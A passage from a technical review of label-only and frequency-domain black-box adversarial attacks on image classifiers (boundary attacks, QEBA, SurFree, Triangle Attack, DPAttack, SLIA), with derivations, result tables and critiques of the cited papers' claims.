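
The attacker can stop at any point and still have a misclassified image. The attack raises $\epsilon$ when it accepts many candidates and lowers it when it accepts few, and it adjusts the noise size $\eta$ in the same way. According to Maho and colleagues, early attacks needed on the order of a million queries per image.

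Guo and colleagues changed the first step so that their low-frequency boundary attack (LF-BA) draws the noise from the low-frequency subspace. They also fixed $\eta$ at 0.2 instead of adjusting it.

A short calculation suggests why such a large noise step suits low frequencies. Let the current image lie on a flat boundary at distance $D$ from the original, let $u$ be the direction from the original to the current image, and let $n$ be the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the wrong class. Both have length one. If $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are fractions of $D$ and the noise points in a direction $v$ perpendicular to $u$, the new image is still misclassified when approximately

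$$\eta\,(v\cdot n)>\Big(\epsilon+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\Big)(u\cdot n).$$

The term $\eta^2/2$ comes from pulling the image back onto the sphere. For a flat boundary, $u\cdot n$ is the shortest distance to the boundary divided by $D$. With a shortest distance of 2.0, as in the Carlini-Wagner test, and $D=12.27$, this is 0.163. At $\eta=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, $v\cdot n$ must then exceed 0.024 for a step to succeed. The typical size of $v\cdot n$ is about 0.0026 for pixel noise and, by the earlier estimate, 0.013 for low-frequency noise at $r=1/8$. About 3% of the low-frequency steps would succeed and almost none of the pixel steps would, so an attacker who uses pixel noise needs a much smaller $\eta$.

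Guo and colleagues ran the low-frequency boundary attack (LF-BA) and the pixel version on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images and up to 30,000 queries per image. LF-BA needed a median of 1,128 queries to reach a mean squared error of 0.001, while the pixel version needed 4,020. LF-BA needed an average of 2,926 queries to reduce the average L2 norm of the perturbation to 6.98, while the pixel version needed 14,217.

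Not all of this saving comes directly from the DCT. The pixel version uses two queries per iteration, one after adding the noise and one after shrinking the perturbation, while LF-BA uses only the second. The median number of iterations is roughly 1,128 for LF-BA and 2,010 for the pixel version, a reduction of 44%, compared with 72% for queries. The DCT is partly why LF-BA can skip the first query, because a large fixed step works with low-frequency noise. However, a pixel version with a small fixed step might also be able to skip it, and Guo and colleagues don't report such a test.

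### Choosing the frequency ratio for each image

LF-BA chooses a frequency ratio for each image by running several attacks in parallel, at $r=1/4$, $1/8$, $1/16$ and $1/32$, and dropping the less successful half every 500 iterations until one ratio remains. This procedure is called Hyperband and is a general method for choosing settings. It is unclear whether the reported median of 1,128 queries includes the runs that Hyperband dropped. If it doesn't, the true median is considerably higher, since at least four runs start together.

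Guo and colleagues also tried keeping the ratio fixed. With larger ratios, the perturbation shrank quickly for the first 2,500 iterations and then stalled. With smaller ratios, it shrank more slowly but ended up smaller.

Maho and colleagues say the usual expectation is the opposite, that a smaller space gives faster progress at first but a larger perturbation in the end. The stall at large ratios can't come from a lack of adversarial images, because a larger low-frequency subspace contains all the smaller ones. The random walk had probably become too inefficient to find them. The Carlini-Wagner attack had found perturbations at $r=1/8$ far smaller than LF-BA's target, so the limits of the subspace probably mattered little at this stage.

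### Estimating the gradient from labels

The boundary attack gets no information from a rejected candidate except that it failed. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) uses both successful and failed candidates to estimate the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps this method but restricts the noise to a subspace.

Let $x_b$ be an image on the boundary, and let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the classifier gives the wrong class that the attacker wants and $-1$ otherwise. QEBA draws $B$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_B$ of length one, sends $x_b+\tau u_i$ for each of them, with a small step $\tau$, and computes

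$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\phi(x_b+\tau u_i)\,u_i .$$

For small $\tau$, the sign of $\phi$ matches the sign of $g\cdot u_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The average therefore estimates the direction of $g$ as in NES, but uses labels instead of losses. QEBA then takes a long step along $\hat g$ and returns to the boundary by binary search towards the original image. It uses 100 queries for each estimate.

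Li and colleagues prove how good the estimate is. They assume that the gradient changes smoothly near $x_b$, that the sampled directions are perpendicular to each other, and that the subspace has an orthonormal basis of $n$ patterns. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is

$$\mathbb E[\cos(\hat g,g)]=c_n\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

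where $\rho$ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by its full length, and $c_n$ lies between $2/\pi$ and 1. In terms of the earlier calculation, $\rho^2$ is the share $s$.

For large $n$, $c_n$ approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so the squared cosine is about $0.64\,sB/n$. Exact slopes along the same directions would give $sB/n$, as in the earlier calculation, so an equally good estimate from signs alone needs about 1.6 times as many samples. Labels are therefore almost as informative as scores on the boundary, and a label-only attack uses most of its extra queries to return to the boundary.

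When the step $\tau$ is not close to zero, the guarantee weakens as the curvature and the number of dimensions $n$ grow. Under the lower bound, the attacker's largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so using 1/16 of the dimensions allows a step four times as long.

QEBA reports that a subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions can reach $\rho=0.5$, raising the expected cosine from about 0.02 to about 0.06. Its formula gives at most 0.052 here, and about 0.041 for large $n$, so the cosine roughly doubles instead of tripling. A $\rho$ of 0.5 means that only a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies in this subspace, whereas the estimate from the Carlini-Wagner errors was 40% in 1/64 of the coefficients. The network was different, and QEBA measures the gradient at boundary images that can be far from the original, but the earlier estimate may well be too high.

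### Does QEBA need the DCT?

Li and colleagues tested three subspaces with 9,408 dimensions each:

- QEBA-S draws a small 56 by 56 noise image and enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224.
- QEBA-F uses the DCT coefficients with the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each side.
- QEBA-I collects 280,000 gradients from five substitute networks and keeps the patterns that account for most of their variation.

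They ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. The table shows the share of attacks that reached each error.

| Mean squared error | Queries | HSJA (pixels) | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
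| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

All three subspaces clearly beat pixel noise. The DCT and the resized images differed by at most two attacks out of 50, so smooth noise matters, and the DCT is only one way to make it. The two also performed almost identically on a network trained to recognise 100 faces from CelebA.

The learned patterns did worse most clearly under the stricter error limit with 10,000 queries. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 gradients are too few to find the best patterns for images with 150,528 pixel values. The theorem does not quite cover the resized images, because neighbouring enlarged pixels overlap and so are not perpendicular.

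### SurFree skips the gradient estimate

The perturbation doesn't shrink while QEBA and HSJA estimate a gradient. These pauses appear as plateaus in Maho and colleagues' plots of perturbation size against the number of queries. Their attack, SurFree, uses no queries to estimate gradients and instead tries one random direction after another.

Take the current boundary image at distance $D$ from the original, with $u$ pointing from the original to it, and pick a random direction $v$ perpendicular to $u$. SurFree searches only the plane that contains both. For an angle $\theta$, it tests the image

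$$x+D\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v).$$

These points form a circle that passes through the original and the current image. The candidate at angle $\theta$ is at distance $D\cos\theta$ from the original, so a larger angle brings it closer. At 20 degrees, for example, the perturbation is 6% smaller than that of the current image.

If the boundary is a straight line in this plane, the circle contains the closest misclassified point, and every smaller angle on the same side also gives a misclassified image. SurFree tries up to six angles, starting with the largest and alternating between the two sides. If one gives a misclassified image, a binary search refines that angle. If none does, SurFree discards $v$, lowers the maximum angle slightly and draws a new direction perpendicular to up to 100 earlier ones.

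The best angle $\psi$ satisfies $\tan\psi=(v\cdot n)/(u\cdot n)$, and for small angles it shortens the perturbation by a fraction of about $\psi^2/2$. The gain thus depends on the squared alignment of $v$ with the gradient, so the search still needs well-aligned directions. The same quantity determines how much a low-frequency subspace can help.

SurFree builds its directions from DCT coefficients. It assigns $-1$, 0 or 1 at random to half of the coefficients, usually the lower frequencies, and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each value by the hyperbolic tangent of the size of the same coefficient in the original image, so the noise is weaker where the image's coefficients are small.

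Maho and colleagues compared several kinds of direction on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet images. The table gives the mean L2 norm after 100 and 1,000 queries.

| Source of directions | Coefficients used | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| DCT of the whole image | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| DCT of the whole image | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
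| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| DCT of 8 by 8 blocks, weighted by image content | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |

The block DCT reduced the perturbation by about 40% after 1,000 queries. With the DCT of the whole image, keeping half of the coefficients helped little, and keeping a quarter made the perturbation larger. This difference is hard to explain by a simple preference for low frequencies, because the lowest quarter of the coefficients covers nearly the same range of frequencies in both transforms, yet the whole-image DCT gives a perturbation twice as large. In addition, GSBA-K did benefit from keeping a quarter of the whole-image coefficients.

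Maho and colleagues attribute the block DCT's gain to better localisation, since each of its patterns covers only one block. But SurFree fills all the blocks with random values at once, so its unweighted noise covers the whole image whether or not it uses blocks. The block DCT also leaves visible edges between blocks. Liu and colleagues say that networks are typically more vulnerable to such block-shaped artefacts. If so, part of the gain would come from the edges rather than the frequencies.

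In the main comparison, all attacks started from the same misclassified image. Within 500 queries, SurFree brought the L2 norm below 10 on 44% of 350 images, compared with 32% for QEBA, 25% for GeoDA (another attack that estimates the boundary's direction from low-frequency noise) and 13% for HSJA. By 2,000 queries the gap had narrowed, with SurFree at 73%, GeoDA at 70% and QEBA at 69%. QEBA moved ahead at around 3,750 queries, and after 10,000 its mean norm was 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

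SurFree's early lead comes from both the geometry and the transform. With the whole-image DCT, it led only up to about 800 queries. On small images of handwritten digits, where it searched pixels directly, without a transform, it led until about 5,000 queries.

QEBA's later advantage also makes sense. The theorem implies that each query in an estimate contributes about 64% of what the exact slope along one direction would. SurFree, by contrast, can use six queries to reject a single direction. It benefits from using each success immediately, but it needs more queries to get the same information.

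### Triangle Attack changes the angle

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, start from the triangle formed by the original, the current misclassified image and the next candidate. Let $\beta$ be the angle at the original and $\alpha$ the angle at the candidate. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the original is

$$D_{\text{new}}=D\,\frac{\sin(\alpha+\beta)}{\sin\alpha},$$

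which is smaller than $D$ when $\beta+2\alpha>180^\circ$. With $\alpha=90^\circ$ the formula becomes $D\cos\beta$, so the candidates lie exactly on SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack starts at this value and then adjusts it. For $\beta=20^\circ$, an $\alpha$ of 100 degrees makes the perturbation 12% smaller instead of 6%, while an $\alpha$ of 80 degrees leaves it the same size.

For each new plane, the attack first tests a small $\beta$ on both sides of the current image. If the classifier labels both candidates correctly, the attack abandons the plane after two queries. Otherwise it uses a binary search to look for a larger $\beta$. It raises $\alpha$ a little after each success and lowers it by less after each failure, since failures are much more common. It also doesn't require the current image to lie exactly on the boundary, which avoids the queries that other attacks use to return to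 the boundary.

The attack takes the random direction for each plane from the lowest 10% of the DCT frequencies. Wang and colleagues present it as the first to use geometry to optimise the perturbation directly in frequency space, and contrast it with SurFree, which works in pixel space. A triangle has the same shape in both spaces, because the DCT preserves lengths and angles. The choice of directions makes the difference, and SurFree also takes its directions from the DCT.

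The perturbation also contains high frequencies, because each plane includes the current perturbation, which still has some of the starting image's high frequencies. These weaken as the attack proceeds, but the low-frequency directions cannot cancel them.

Wang and colleagues report that, on five ImageNet models, their attack has a much higher success rate within 1,000 queries than earlier label-only attacks. In their ablation, the same search performed very poorly in pixel space. The attack's geometry depends heavily on low-frequency directions, as expected if the gain per plane grows with the squared alignment.

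Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, criticise the rule for $\alpha$ because it assumes that a smaller $\alpha$ always makes a misclassified candidate easier to find. Whether this is true depends on the shape of the boundary. They draw a curved boundary on which the attack keeps lowering $\alpha$ until its queries run out, although a larger value would have worked.

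TARL keeps the low-frequency directions and learns from past queries when to raise or lower $\alpha$. The TARL paper reports that it matches or beats Triangle Attack with half as many queries, a gain that would come from the search alone. The published algorithm is puzzling, though, because as written it rewards failure more than success. A misclassified candidate earns a reward equal to minus its L2 norm, while a failed one earns zero.

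CGBA (Reza et al., 2023) is a label-only predecessor of GSBA-K and uses the same kind of semicircular search along the boundary. Meng et al. list it among the attacks that achieved smaller perturbations than earlier attacks on ImageNet, with budgets above 1,000 queries.

### DPAttack starts with a better guess

All the attacks described so far start from noise or an unrelated image and focus on the search that follows. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, also tries to improve the starting point. It mainly limits the L-infinity norm and is one of a family of attacks that change every pixel value by the same amount $t$, either up or down. The perturbation is $t\,d$, where $d$ is a list of plus and minus signs. The attacker looks for the signs for which the attack succeeds with the smallest $t$.

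RayS, an earlier attack of this kind, starts with all signs positive. It flips the signs in one half of the image, then the other, then in each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the decision boundary. ADBA uses fewer queries because it compares two flips without measuring either distance precisely.

DPAttack computes its starting signs from the original image in four steps, without sending any queries:

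1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels, divide it into square blocks and apply the DCT to each block.
2. For each frequency and channel, measure how much the coefficient varies from block to block.
3. Draw random coefficients with the same standard deviations.
4. Apply the inverse DCT and keep only the sign of the result at each pixel value.

The attack uses about 15 queries per image on ordinary networks to choose the block size. It also tests a second starting pattern, made from coloured squares and smoothed with a wavelet filter, and uses whichever pattern reaches the boundary sooner.

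Liu and colleagues measured how far the boundary lies from the original in the direction of each starting pattern on ResNet-50.

| Starting pattern | Mean L-infinity distance | Median L-infinity distance | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 | 49.4 |
| Image of another class | 0.362 | 0.364 | 55.2 |
| All signs positive (ADBA) | 0.354 | 0.339 | 114.9 |
| Alternating runs of plus and minus | 0.108 | 0.072 | 39.3 |
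| Coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 | 35.1 |
| Block DCT | 0.078 | 0.069 | 28.9 |

The block DCT gives the closest starting point on every measure. But alternating runs of signs, which don't use the DCT, have nearly the same median L-infinity distance. Most of the improvement over noise seems to come from patches of equal sign, and a smaller amount from the image's own frequencies.

Liu and colleagues justify using those frequencies by arguing that a network is most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images, but the evidence for this is mixed. On a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was at least 0.81 in all three channels. On ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, where the networks were by far the most sensitive.

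### What do the theorems about DPAttack assume?

One theorem says that the starting signs agree with the signs of the gradient more often than chance. It represents the gradient by a random signal $h$ with its own strength at each frequency. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the starting noise and $h$ at pixel value $i$, the expected agreement, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, is at least

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho_i-\varepsilon,$$

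where $N$ is the number of pixel values and $\varepsilon$ is the error from using $h$ in place of the real gradient. The theorem requires the first term to be positive and larger than $\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes this positive correlation without explaining it, and matching strengths at each frequency cannot provide it. DPAttack draws its noise without knowing the gradient, and every pattern is as likely as its negative. The noise's average correlation with any fixed gradient is therefore zero, as it is for ordinary noise.

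Liu and colleagues measured a higher alignment for the block-DCT start than for the other starts. But the squared alignment more plausibly explains the closer boundary, because it can be larger than for pixel noise even if the average alignment is zero. Trying several block sizes also gives the attacker several patterns to choose from.

In its second part, the search, DPAttack treats each unbroken run of equal signs in the starting pattern as one unit. RayS and ADBA instead divide the image into equal parts regardless of the starting pattern, so a part can mix pixels that should go up with pixels that should go down. On ImageNet, DPAttack's grouping reduces about 150,000 pixel values to roughly 20,000, 11,000 or 6,000 units for block sizes of 4, 8 and 16. DPAttack arranges the units in a tree, flips large groups before smaller ones, and compares candidates in pairs. If only one of a pair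 is misclassified, DPAttack also compares it with a stored earlier success.

Two further theorems about this search assume that the gradient's signs form coherent patches and that the starting signs already agree with them slightly. Under these assumptions, after any number of queries, the signs found by the new search agree with the gradient's on average at least as well as those found by equal division. To recover all the signs, equal division needs at least on the order of $\log_2(N/b)$ queries for a patch of $b$ pixel values, while the new search needs a number of queries proportional to the number of runs that overlap the patch.

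Liu and colleagues checked the assumption of coherent patches on the strongest 2% of gradient components. In convolutional networks, the patches were only about one pixel value long. Equal division would take 16 to 17 queries per patch, while each patch overlaps only about one run. However, a patch that small usually lies inside a single run whether or not the run fits the gradient. With 11,000 units, a run contains about 14 values on average, and flipping it to correct one value also changes the others. So these measurements don't support the assumption, and the attack does not work through the full recovery that the bound describes. Liu and colleagues note that a partial match is enough for success.

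### How much of DPAttack's gain comes from the DCT?

On ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, DPAttack was most clearly ahead at small budgets.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a budget of 1,000 queries, successful DPAttack runs used a median of 36, compared with 97 for ADBA. When the block size was fixed, so that no queries were needed to choose it, DPAttack succeeded on 37% of the images within ten queries, which means the starting pattern needed hardly any further search on those images.

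These numbers aren't comparable with LF-BA's median of 1,128 because DPAttack's L-infinity limit allows L2 norms of up to about 19, above LF-BA's limit of 12.27. DPAttack is also untargeted. Liu and colleagues say its starting pattern contains no information about where a target class's features should appear, which may limit its use in targeted attacks.

DPAttack also outperformed ADBA on a large CLIP model, which matches images with text. With 50 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of the images and ADBA on 7.5%.

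Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the starting pattern from that of the search method by combining different starting patterns with either ADBA's equal division or their own search method. The table shows attack success rates within 500 queries on a vision transformer and an adversarially trained WideResNet-50.

| Starting pattern | Transformer, equal division | Transformer, new search | WideResNet, equal division | WideResNet, new search |
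|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| All signs positive | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Alternating runs | 63.5% | 82.5% | 27.5% | 44.0% |
| Coloured squares | 75.5% | 81.5% | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Block DCT | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

With equal division, the block-DCT start did no better than an all-plus start on the transformer and much worse on the WideResNet. It helped only when the search kept its patches together. Even then, it beat the alternating runs by just three percentage points (six of 200 images) on each network, and the coloured squares did slightly better on the WideResNet.

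## Are the lowest frequencies the right coefficients to change?

Most transform-based attacks search the same low-frequency coefficients in every image, although images differ in their frequency content. DPAttack shapes its starting pattern after the frequencies of the image under attack. Largest-coefficient selection also adapts to the image. The attacker ranks the image's coefficients by size and changes only the top $k$, whatever their frequency.

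The main argument for changing the largest coefficients, made in 2021, is that they carry most of an image's information. A classifier should therefore depend on them most, and changing them should fool it in fewer queries than changing the lowest frequencies.

### How far do the two selections differ?

The proponents compared the largest coefficients with those in the low-frequency corner, using 10,000 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. For each image, they took an equal number of each and counted how many of the largest lay outside the corner.

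| Coefficients in each set | Corner per channel | Largest ones outside the corner | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 8 by 8 | 77 | 40% |
| 768 | 16 by 16 | 229 | 39% |
| 3,072 | 32 by 32 | 983 | 32% |

The middle row seems to contain a misprint, since 229 of 768 is only 30%. A count of 299 would give the reported 39%.

The proponents conclude that many of the largest coefficients belong to middle or high frequencies, but the smallest corner stops at frequency 7 out of 255. A coefficient at frequency 8 counts as outside it, although an attack with $r=1/8$ would search up to frequency 31. In the last row of the table, which corresponds to $r=1/8$, the two sets share 68% of their members, compared with about 1.6% for two unrelated sets of this size.

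This overlap limits how much the choice of coefficients can matter. By the earlier alignment calculation, the gain from searching a set of a given size depends on the share of the gradient's squared length in that set. The two selections have two thirds of their coefficients in common, so any difference in gain must come from the remaining third.

### What does surviving accuracy show?

The proponents trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to show that classifiers depend on the largest coefficients. They deleted part of each test image's coefficients and measured the networks' accuracy on what was left. The table shows three of the networks, and the other three gave similar results.

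| Coefficients kept | EfficientNet-B1 | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.46% | 91.37% | 93.27% |
| Largest 50% | 94.78% | 90.73% | 92.60% |
| Largest 30% | 91.06% | 87.59% | 90.32% |
| Lowest-frequency 50% | 80.25% | 79.30% | 80.83% |
| Lowest-frequency 30% | 75.85% | 73.29% | 79.40% |
| Highest-frequency 50% | 37.36% | 20.89% | 31.42% |

The advantage of keeping the largest coefficients is almost mathematically guaranteed. Because the DCT preserves the L2 norm, the squared error from deleting coefficients equals the sum of their squares, so keeping the largest ones gives the smallest possible error for any number kept. The network's input is then closer to the original image, so its higher accuracy is unsurprising.

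An attacker needs to know how much the classifier's score moves when a coefficient changes slightly, which the deletion test doesn't measure. Take a linear classifier with the score $\sum_i w_iV_i$, where $V_i$ are the coefficients and $w_i$ the weights. Deleting coefficient $i$ changes the score by $w_iV_i$, but nudging it by $\varepsilon$ changes the score by $w_i\varepsilon$, whatever the size of $V_i$. Suppose one coefficient is 10 with a weight of 1, and another is 0.1 with a weight of 5. Deleting them changes the score by 10 and 0.5, which makes the first look twenty times as important. Nudging them by 0.2 changes the score by 0.2 and 1.0, so the second moves it five times as much.

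A coefficient's size and the network's sensitivity to it could still be correlated in practice, because a network can only learn from coefficients that vary between images. However, the sensitivity measurements for DPAttack gave mixed support for a similar idea.

The meaning of "low frequency" in this accuracy test is also somewhat unclear. The proponents' DCT formula treats the image as one long list of pixels, but their overlap counts imply a two-dimensional transform. If they used the formula as written, the lowest-frequency half contained all the vertical detail and none of the finest horizontal detail, whereas a low-frequency corner would exclude the finest detail in both directions.

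### Random noise on the largest coefficients

In the random version of the attack, the attacker adds Gaussian noise to the selected coefficients, transforms the result back into an image and reads the label. The attack succeeds if the label is wrong and the mean squared error is at most 0.001. As described, each query is an independent draw, so if a draw succeeds with probability $p$, the attack needs $1/p$ queries on average. The number of queries therefore measures how common adversarial images are in the chosen set, as in the noise test by Guo and colleagues.

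The proponents used $k=8$ and noise with a variance of 1 on CIFAR-10. If $k$ is the total number of coefficients, the squared norm of this noise averages 8, while the error limit for a 32 by 32 colour image is 3.07. About 93% of draws would exceed the limit, and the query counts would depend on whether the attacker shrinks or discards them.

On all six networks, noise on the largest coefficients needed fewer queries than noise on the lowest frequencies. But this comparison used CIFAR-10, where low frequencies gave SimBA no advantage over pixels. It is weak evidence that the largest coefficients would also do better on ImageNet, where low frequencies have a large advantage over pixels.

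### Moving towards another class

The directed version assumes that the attacker has a few labelled images of every class. It builds the perturbation as follows:

1. Transform every image, keep its $k$ largest coefficients, set the others to zero and scale the result to length one. Call the result $\hat s_i$ for the image under attack.
2. Among the images of other classes, find the one whose vector $\hat s_j$ has the largest inner product with $\hat s_i$.
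3. Subtract $\delta(\hat s_i-\hat s_j)$ from the original coefficients, where $\delta$ is a single number that sets the strength, and transform back.

This weakens the image's own pattern and adds some of the other image's pattern. Coefficients that are equal in both vectors stay the same, which avoids wasted changes.

The size of the perturbation follows directly. The DCT preserves the L2 norm, so for $N$ pixel values the mean squared error is

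$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\delta^2}{N}\|\hat s_i-\hat s_j\|_2^2=\frac{2\delta^2}{N}\big(1-\langle\hat s_i,\hat s_j\rangle\big),$$

because both vectors have length one. Their inner product is at least $-1$, so the error is at most $4\delta^2/N$. For the closest pair the inner product is usually positive, which lowers the bound to $2\delta^2/N$. On a CIFAR-10 image, $\delta=1.24$ then keeps the error within 0.001. With an inner product of 0.9, the attacker can raise $\delta$ to 3.9 under the same limit.

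The proponents ran the attack with 20, 30 and 40 coefficients and an error of at most 0.001.

| Network | Misclassified, 30 largest | Misclassified, 30 lowest | Advantage over the three values of $k$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 21.5% | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.2% | 23.9% | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 22.3% | 20.8% | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| Inception V3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
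| EfficientNet-B0 | 18.8% | 17.7% | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 15.5% | 14.7% | 0.6 to 1.1 |

If each rate comes from all 10,000 test images, its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, and the difference between two independent rates has a standard error of nearly 0.6. The actual uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller, because both versions attack the same images. The largest coefficients do better in all 18 comparisons, but these comparisons reuse the same images and overlapping sets of coefficients, so they are far from independent. A small advantage on CIFAR-10 is plausible for most of the networks, but the margins for ResNet-50 are too small to support one.

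The perturbations may also differ in size. The low-frequency vectors of two images always use the same $k$ positions, but their largest coefficients are partly in different positions, and a position that only one image uses adds nothing to the inner product. The inner product is therefore likely to be lower for the largest coefficients, which would make the perturbation larger at the same $\delta$. The squared error is twice as large at an inner product of 0.90 as at 0.95. A shared limit of 0.001 doesn't rule out such a difference, which could account for an advantage of one percentage point.

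The proponents also tested the random version on a network that they had trained with Google's Cloud Vision platform, on 20,938 pictures of ten kinds of animal, and then downloaded. The network misclassified 132 of 500 images with noise on the largest coefficients and 129 with noise on the lowest frequencies. This difference is too small to favour either selection. Even if the results differed on only three images, all three would favour the same selection by chance one time in four.

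Their remaining experiments show that the attack can work on other systems, but not that the selection is better. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, proved highly vulnerable on handwritten digits. YOLOv5, a program that locates and labels objects, mislabelled some images of skin lesions or detected nothing in them, but the proponents show only a few examples. They used $\delta=15$ when comparing the attack on digits with one that trains a substitute network. On images of 784 pixels, this would keep the mean squared error within 0.001 only for inner products above 0.998, so the perturbations were probably far larger than in the main tests.

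Maho and colleagues ran a cleaner test on ImageNet, using SurFree with and without weighting the noise by image content. This weighting is a milder form of largest-coefficient selection, applied within a set of mostly low frequencies. It reduced the mean perturbation by 11% after 100 queries and by 4% after 1,000.

### SLIA searches the low-frequency wavelet band

A wavelet transform offers a different way to choose coefficients. *Decision-Based Black-Box Attack Specific to Large-Size Images*, by Wang and Wang, presents SLIA, a label-only attack that changes only the LL sub-band, the version of the image at half the width and height that a single wavelet step produces. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the sub-band has 37,632 coefficients, a quarter of the total. "Large-size" here means ordinary ImageNet images, which are much larger than those in CIFAR-10.

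SLIA estimates the gradient at the decision boundary the way HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) does, but adds noise only to the LL sub-band. The first estimate uses 100 queries, and later estimates use more.

In untargeted attacks, SLIA also starts from a different image than HSJA. SLIA replaces only the original's LL sub-band with random values and keeps its fine detail, whereas HSJA starts from noise over the whole image. In targeted attacks, all the methods start from the same photograph of the target class. The table gives mean L2 norms on 100 ImageNet images, first for HSJA and then for SLIA.

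| Test | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 28.69 / 14.73 | 9.12 / 4.85 | 5.46 / 3.59 | 3.31 / 2.98 |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 54.85 / 49.10 | 27.54 / 26.21 | 17.04 / 16.16 | 9.34 / 9.06 |
| VGG-16, targeted | 67.36 / 56.25 | 40.49 / 26.27 | 27.47 / 15.08 | 18.17 / 10.18 |
| DenseNet-201, targeted | 67.92 / 54.32 | 30.63 / 19.56 | 15.79 / 13.13 | 8.62 / 7.70 |

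On ResNet-50, SLIA halved the perturbation after 1,000 queries in the untargeted test but reduced it by only 10% in the targeted one. Much of its early lead there probably came from the better starting image. LHS-BA, an attack that spreads its noise samples more evenly, came within 4% of SLIA in the targeted test on ResNet-50. The wavelet restriction itself made a bigger difference on VGG-16, where it cut the perturbation by up to 45%.

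SLIA does better when the L-infinity norm measures the perturbation. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, it reduced the largest pixel change after 5,000 queries from 0.267 to 0.146.

The LL sub-band covers roughly the lower half of the frequencies along each side, so SLIA searches much the same space as a DCT attack with $r=1/2$. GSBA-K did better at $r=1/4$, so SLIA might improve with another wavelet step, which would leave 1/16 of the coefficients. Wang and Wang compared SLIA only with the boundary attack, HSJA and LHS-BA, so their results don't show whether wavelets work better than the low-frequency DCT noise in QEBA.

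### Where do wavelet packets place the perturbation?

An ordinary wavelet transform repeatedly splits only the low-frequency part. A wavelet packet transform also splits the high-frequency parts, so three rounds produce eight bands of equal width. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets to look for the frequencies that white-box attacks change. They made adversarial images with two gradient-based attacks on four networks and three datasets. They then computed the cosine similarity between the original and adversarial images' coefficients in each band, and took a low value as a sign of a strong perturbation.

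They label the low part of each split "a" and the high part "d". The similarity was lowest in the bands "daa" and "dad", so they concluded that perturbations concentrate in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. In their closing section, they state the reverse, that perturbations concentrate in the low-frequency parts of high-frequency bands. The contradiction remains in the journal version, *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026).

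The published averages suggest that the first letter of a band's name stands for the first split. On that reading, the similarity of every band lies between those of the two bands it splits into, as one would expect. In Zhang and colleagues' diagram, the last letter stands for the first split, and on that reading two of the six bands break this pattern. For example, "da" has a similarity of 0.676, although its two parts would have 0.899 and 0.851.

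So "daa" and "dad" most likely come from the high-frequency half. They would then be in its "low-frequency part", which contains the highest frequencies in the image, not middle ones. This is because the wavelet packet transform keeps only every second value after each split, which reverses the order of frequencies in the high part. For example, in the fastest possible ripple, $1,-1,1,-1$, the difference within each pair of neighbouring values is the same, so the next split puts these differences in its low part. The table lists the bands by their real frequencies.

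| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.971 |
| add | 0.939 |
| ada | 0.899 |
| dda | 0.851 |
| ddd | 0.770 |
| dad | 0.692 |
| daa | 0.647 |

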